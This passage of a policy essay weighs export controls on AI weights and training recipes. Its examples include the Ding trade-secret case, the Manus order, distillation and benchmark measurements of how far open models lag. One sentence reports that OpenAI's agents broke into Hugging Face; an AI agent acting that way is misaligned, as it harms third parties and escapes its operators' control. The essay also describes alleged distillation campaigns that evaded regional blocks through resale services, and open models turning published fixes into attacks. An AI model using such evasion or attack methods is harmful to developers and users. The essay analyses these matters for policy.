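Trade-secret law doesn't need a technical threshold either. Prosecutors have to show that the information was secret and valuable, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that somebody took it.

From May 2022 to May 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files to a personal account, more than 1,000 of them according to the indictment (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). They covered Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, so he took mostly cluster engineering, one of the less published parts of a recipe. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan, and circulated a document about Google's platform that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" (quoted from the indictment in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

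In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution.

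The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The deemed export rule would not have kept Ding from the files. He became a permanent resident in 2021, before the copying began, so Google needed no licence to show them to him. Sending controlled files to China would have been an export, but someone already stealing files could easily ignore a licence requirement.

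Prosecution comes only after a theft, when the know-how may already have spread. Trade-secret law also gives the government no say when the owner agrees to a transfer, so it would not have stopped Google from selling the same files to a Chinese company. Nor does it generally stop engineers from using their ordinary skill and experience in a new job, including much of the judgement needed when a training run is failing.

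The United States can sanction companies that its prosecutors can't bring to court. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft. It first used that law in February, against a Russian and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The State Department accused MiraclePlus of financing Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan.

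### China's catalogue and the Manus order

China controls some techniques by name, without first listing a product that requires them. Each entry in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names a technology and gives "control points" that describe what the entry covers. Some control points have numerical limits, but many are short descriptions. Companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) explains.

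The prohibited part includes algorithms for encrypting the control signals of Chinese satellites. In 2020 the government added speech technologies and personalised recommendation based on data analysis to the restricted part. Many observers saw this as a response to American pressure on ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose recommendation algorithm was a large part of its value.

An entry that names a technique avoids the problem of the missing model, and it could cover a reinforcement-learning method directly. But a description such as "personalised recommendation" gives exporters less certainty than subtracting technologies A, B and C, because thousands of online shops do something similar. The catalogue also serves purposes far removed from weapons, and much of it protects a commercial lead. It prohibits exporting the formula for a traditional calligraphy ink, and CSET interprets the battery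 technologies added in 2025 as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

In the Manus case, the Chinese government used its power over foreign investment. Manus is an AI agent from the start-up Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March the authorities restricted two co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal, which had already closed.

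Meta said it had "complied fully with applicable law" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, China claimed authority because teams in China had built the technology, regardless of where the company was registered. In 2025, BIS similarly claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips subject to US jurisdiction.

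Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Manus told users that it was returning to independence and would delete some of their data (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Although a government can make a buyer return shares and shut off access to files, it can't make engineers forget what they learned in the months they worked together. Meta had also already built some of the technology into its own products. China's order probably does more to discourage other founders from selling than to recover know-how from Meta.

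The restriction on the founders' travel also shows how far a government may have to go to control what people know. A licence requirement for documents would have been much milder, but it would not have kept the founders' skills in China.

### The cost to staff and research

A US control on recipes would heavily affect the laboratories' own employees. Under the deemed export rule, a laboratory might need a licence before an employee on a work visa could read the settings for a training run. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many of them will be citizens or permanent residents by now and so exempt, but newer recruits often are neither.

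Such a rule would delay the work of honest employees on visas, while someone in Ding's position would need no licence. It could also drive skilled people abroad. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communism. In 1955 it let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme and helped the country more than any exported drawings would have.

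Universities would be better protected because the fundamental research exemption covers work they intend to publish. Joint projects would suffer if a company shared an unpublished method with a professor whose students came from several countries. As with weights, a company could avoid the licence by publishing the technique.

BIS could limit these burdens by controlling only a nearly complete training recipe, so that two engineers could discuss a single technique without a licence. It already takes this approach to "use" technology, which generally needs a licence only when it covers all six activities in the definition of "use". For AI, BIS might require a licence when a company gives an outside recipient enough unpublished material for a competent team to reproduce a model above a capability threshold with a stated amount of compute. That material would usually include the data pipeline,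 the training code with its settings, the reinforcement-learning tasks, and the records of failed runs.

Employees could be exempt, as most were under the 2025 rule on weights. As with collections of attack tasks, officials would have to add up everything a recipient gets over a year or two. They would also struggle to check whether a package is complete. They could have a team that has never worked for the developer train a small model with it, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a small model might not show how much the recipe would help at full size. A full-size test would mean paying for the training run again.

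## How fast AI know-how spreads and how long a threshold lasts

A licence requirement for weights or a training recipe works only until the buyer can get the same capability another way. Fast computers took a year or two to become that widely available. In most measurements made in 2026, the best open-weight models were three to ten months behind the best closed ones, and a capability can also spread in ways these measurements don't capture.

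### Five routes

An open-weight release gives recipients a finished capability. When the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence in June 2026, anyone could download it, run it and pass it on. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed a billion downloads, according to National Law Review. Hardware is not a major obstacle either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. But recipients don't get the training data or the records of failed runs, so they can't necessarily build the next model.

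AI developers can learn methods from each other's papers, and even an announcement that doesn't explain the method can help them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining in detail how it trained the model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview's scores on several of them 4.3 months later. DeepSeek's researchers may have worked out the method once they knew that one existed, or learned from the answers of American models. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

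Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that published papers leave out, such as how to rescue a failing training run and which ideas their last employer tried and dropped. As in weapons programmes, this tacit knowledge spreads slowly because one engineer knows only part of a training recipe. In California, the law does little to stop such moves because the state generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

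Theft of the weights gives the thief the whole model at once. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur working for some days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled individual working for some weeks | $10,000 |
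| SL3 | A criminal group or insiders, about 10 people for some months | $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading cyber agency, about 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, about 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of the risk from a determined state implies that its security is below SL5 on this scale. Export licensing can still keep a stolen model from everyone else, as long as the thief does not share it.

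In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to get 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train a Qwen model. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times and based on more than 300 Chinese documents, explains that distillation can transfer selected skills to a cheaper model but can't reproduce everything the stronger model does or remove the need for advanced computing.

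Distillation is cheap, though. Five billion tokens of answers would cost $125,000 at an assumed $25 per million tokens. But five billion tokens is only a three-thousandth of the 15 trillion that a large model might learn from in its main training run, so a developer still needs a good base model, and distillation helps most with the later stages of training.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

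The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusations in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got round regional blocks through "transfer stations", which resell access and hide where a request comes from. They also allegedly divided the work among shared premium accounts.

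The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They listed the American models and the skills involved, but published no measurement of how much any Chinese model had gained from it. They also wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek might have used the two American models for later versions of V3, but not in the period given.

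Another claim is that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days by then because of the June export order. That is long enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, but K3's general ability must have come mostly from other sources.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If that data cost around $125,000, including it would hardly change the total. The reported figure also omits the larger amount that American companies spent on the models that generated the data.

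China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In private, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they committed to nothing specific. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was only one reason for the developers' progress, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

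Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. American companies may be distilling Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for one of its own models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that covert, industrial-scale distillation could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against the practice. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS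 and the Justice Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage.

The companies acted faster. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history they send to Claude, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' advice to look for accounts that run around the clock and to send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Developers that follow this advice will sometimes give a worse model to honest customers who run automated jobs all night, and they still won't stop distillers who buy logs of other people's conversations.

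These defences may already be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The BIS rule on remote computing could delay the model further, into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. However, the sources are anonymous, and companies miss release dates for many reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

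### Measuring the lag

Most estimates of the lag take the best open-weight model and find when a closed model first performed as well. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used cyber tasks and simulated networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields, then did the same for GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis.

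| Who measured it | Open models | Tasks | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
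| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI found a lag of eight months using tests it had chosen in advance, including some that nobody outside could have trained on. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one set of mathematics problems but lost by 44% to 60% on CAISI's private programming test. *How far behind are open models* also found a longer lag on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). The paper suggests that the lag in practical work is probably larger still, because developers train models on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks.

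Testers can also make an open model look worse than it is. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. People who keep their tests private often use an open model hosted by a third party, which may run it badly.

The estimates also count from a closed model's release, so they omit the time its developer had the model before then. thezvi points out in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that a lag of four to seven months leaves out Mythos-class models. On a test of turning software flaws into attacks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

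To estimate how long a new control will last, a government needs to predict when open models will match today's best closed model. This is harder than measuring past lags, which cover only the gaps that open models have already closed. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that it had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had been growing since January 2025. A cautious official might plan for four months and not count on a longer lag.

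Lower cost can shorten the lag in practice. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with a closed model. The extra attempts would help with a step that the open model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

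### How fast the necessary compute falls

A threshold can also lose its value because the capability gets cheaper to produce. Estimates of how much efficiency improves each year range from about 3 to 60 times.

The lowest estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that relates how well a model predicts text to its size, its training data and the year. They concluded that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

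*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed models on a common capability scale, even if they had been tested on different benchmarks. It then compared models' capability with their training compute, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied how quickly later developers could match an earlier result. He grouped models by benchmark score and estimated that the lowest training compute in each group fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, depending on the data and method.

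These studies measure somewhat different things. Training a model to reason step by step raises its benchmark scores much more than its accuracy at predicting text, so the first method misses most of that gain. Scher's figures include what followers learn from the leaders, including by distillation, and the first developer to reach a score often uses more compute than necessary. Followers' speed is what matters for export controls, but Scher's estimates also count training aimed at the benchmarks as progress. The lower two estimates are safer to use in a calculation, as long as officials remember that the decline could be much faster.

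If a capability needs 10^26 operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years it needs

*10^26 ÷ g^t operations*

The costs below start from the earlier figure of about $140 million for 10^26 operations.

| Gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Cost after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16 million | 25 months |
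| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | $550,000 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 | 7 months |

Today, a Chinese company that rents just under the limit of 12 million units would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. If efficiency triples each year, a company renting the same amount two years from now would need about 14 months to produce the same capability. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would need less than four months.

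The calculation assumes that the gains continue at a steady rate, that they apply to the dangerous capability as much as to general test scores, and that the new methods reach the company. It also assumes that 10^26 operations is the least that would produce the capability today. Gundlach and colleagues found that the methods behind the largest gains work best at large scale, so a small group may benefit less than the table suggests. But a group that starts from an open-weight model can skip most of the training.

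### A narrow band

Suppose that a rule, like entry 4E091, exempts everything below the best open model, that the compute behind the best closed model grows fivefold a year, and that open models trail by four months. The controlled models then lie in a band between the best open model and the best closed one, whose width in compute is

*5^(4/12) ≈ 1.7*

If the best open model corresponds to 10^26 operations, the control covers models from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26. With a lag of eight months, the upper limit is 2.9 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown four to five times a year, which supports the assumption about compute, but growth could slow if chips or electricity run short.

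A narrow range of compute can still contain many products. The best open model that Epoch AI had scored by late May 2026 was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6 points. At least 14 closed models from four companies scored higher, the oldest from November 2025. The highest scored 159.4, while Kimi K2.6's margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3. Some of that uncertainty is probably shared by all the models, but officials could easily have trouble showing that a particular closed model was better than the best open one.

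The factor of 1.7 also depends on the assumption that open and closed developers need the same compute for the same result, which Epoch AI's own estimates contradict. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly 6.6 × 10^25, and Grok 4 scored 147.4 with roughly 5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI calls both of these compute figures speculative. If the figures are right, Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

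The band may therefore be far wider than 1.7 in actual operations, but some models in it would be no better than models anyone can download for free. If officials defined the band by tested capability, it would include only models that can do something no published model can. A control on any of those models would then last as long as the lag, however much compute the model took to train.

### What a few months are worth

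Those who favour controls argue that a few months give defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards. How much the window is worth depends on how long the defence takes:

*months of exposure = time needed for the defence − lag*

There is no exposure if the defence is ready before the lag ends. Suppose defenders start work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and other measures could stretch the lag from four months to eight. A browser maker that needs three months to fix its software is safe either way. A company that needs nine months to repair its network would see its exposure fall from five months to one. A hospital that needs three years to replace its equipment would see its exposure fall only from 32 months to 28. The extra months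 are therefore worth most when the defence takes somewhat longer than the present lag.

Defenders can use the window only if they have the model. The June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's customers and interrupted AISI's testing for weeks, which left less time to prepare. Security fixes can also help attackers before they protect users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. Software makers therefore have to deliver fixes quickly as well as find them.

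Supporters of open models think withholding them hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

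Both arguments have force in cybersecurity, where attackers can use the same ability to find a flaw as owners who want to repair it. Delangue's argument is weaker for biological weapons. A model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't help hospitals as much, and vaccines and protective equipment take longer to distribute than software.

Requiring a licence to export closed weights doesn't itself lengthen the lag, because it doesn't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from training and publishing their own models. Limits on chips and distillation may lengthen it. The licence requirement keeps the closed weights out of reach until a comparable model is published. If the lag is only four months, critics can fairly say that this is a small benefit for a large administrative burden. The benefit would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, because most other buyers would then wait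 longer, although the Chinese government would not.

### Reviewing the threshold

The yearly review that Goodman and colleagues recommended for computers is too slow for models. If a government sets a threshold at the level of the best closed model and open models catch up after four months, an annual review leaves an ineffective control in force for eight months. It would be better to review the threshold every three months, and also within 30 days of any open release that beats its predecessors on automated tests. The 30-day deadline seems feasible, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model came out.

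At each review, testers would measure what the best published model can do on each controlled task, after removing its safeguards and training it further. They would record how much compute its developer used, what an attempt costs, and how many months it trails the first closed model that could do the task. Officials would also ask defenders how much more time they need. The findings would lead to different changes:

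| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| A published model does the task as well as the controlled ones | Drop the threshold for that task |
| The same, but closed models still lead on a more dangerous version of the task | Raise the threshold to that version |
| Practical trials show that a lesser ability is enough for the weapon, and no published model has it | Lower the threshold |
| Developers reach the same ability with less compute | Lower the compute filter and retest models that were just below it |

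The last change would lower the compute filter over time, whereas the 2025 rule only allowed the compute figure to rise. The filter has to fall to keep picking out the same capability as training becomes more efficient. A filter set at 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after a year if efficiency improves threefold a year, or to about 1.7 × 10^24 if it improves sixfold. Testers would then have many more models to examine, so they would have to clear most of them with automated tests.

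When officials drop a threshold, they should end the licence requirement on the same day, because exporters would otherwise have to withhold something that is freely available. They might keep a threshold a few months longer if the published model is much harder to use or can do the task only occasionally. That exception should expire unless new tests support it.

Suppose a government had set a cyber threshold in February 2026 at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month. GLM-5.2 matched that level on AISI's short tasks in June, so a review within 30 days would have ended the control in July, after about five months. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, so a threshold based on attacking a whole network would have remained in force after the same review. Officials could also have raised the short-task threshold to the level of Mythos Preview,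 which GLM-5.2 did not come close to matching.
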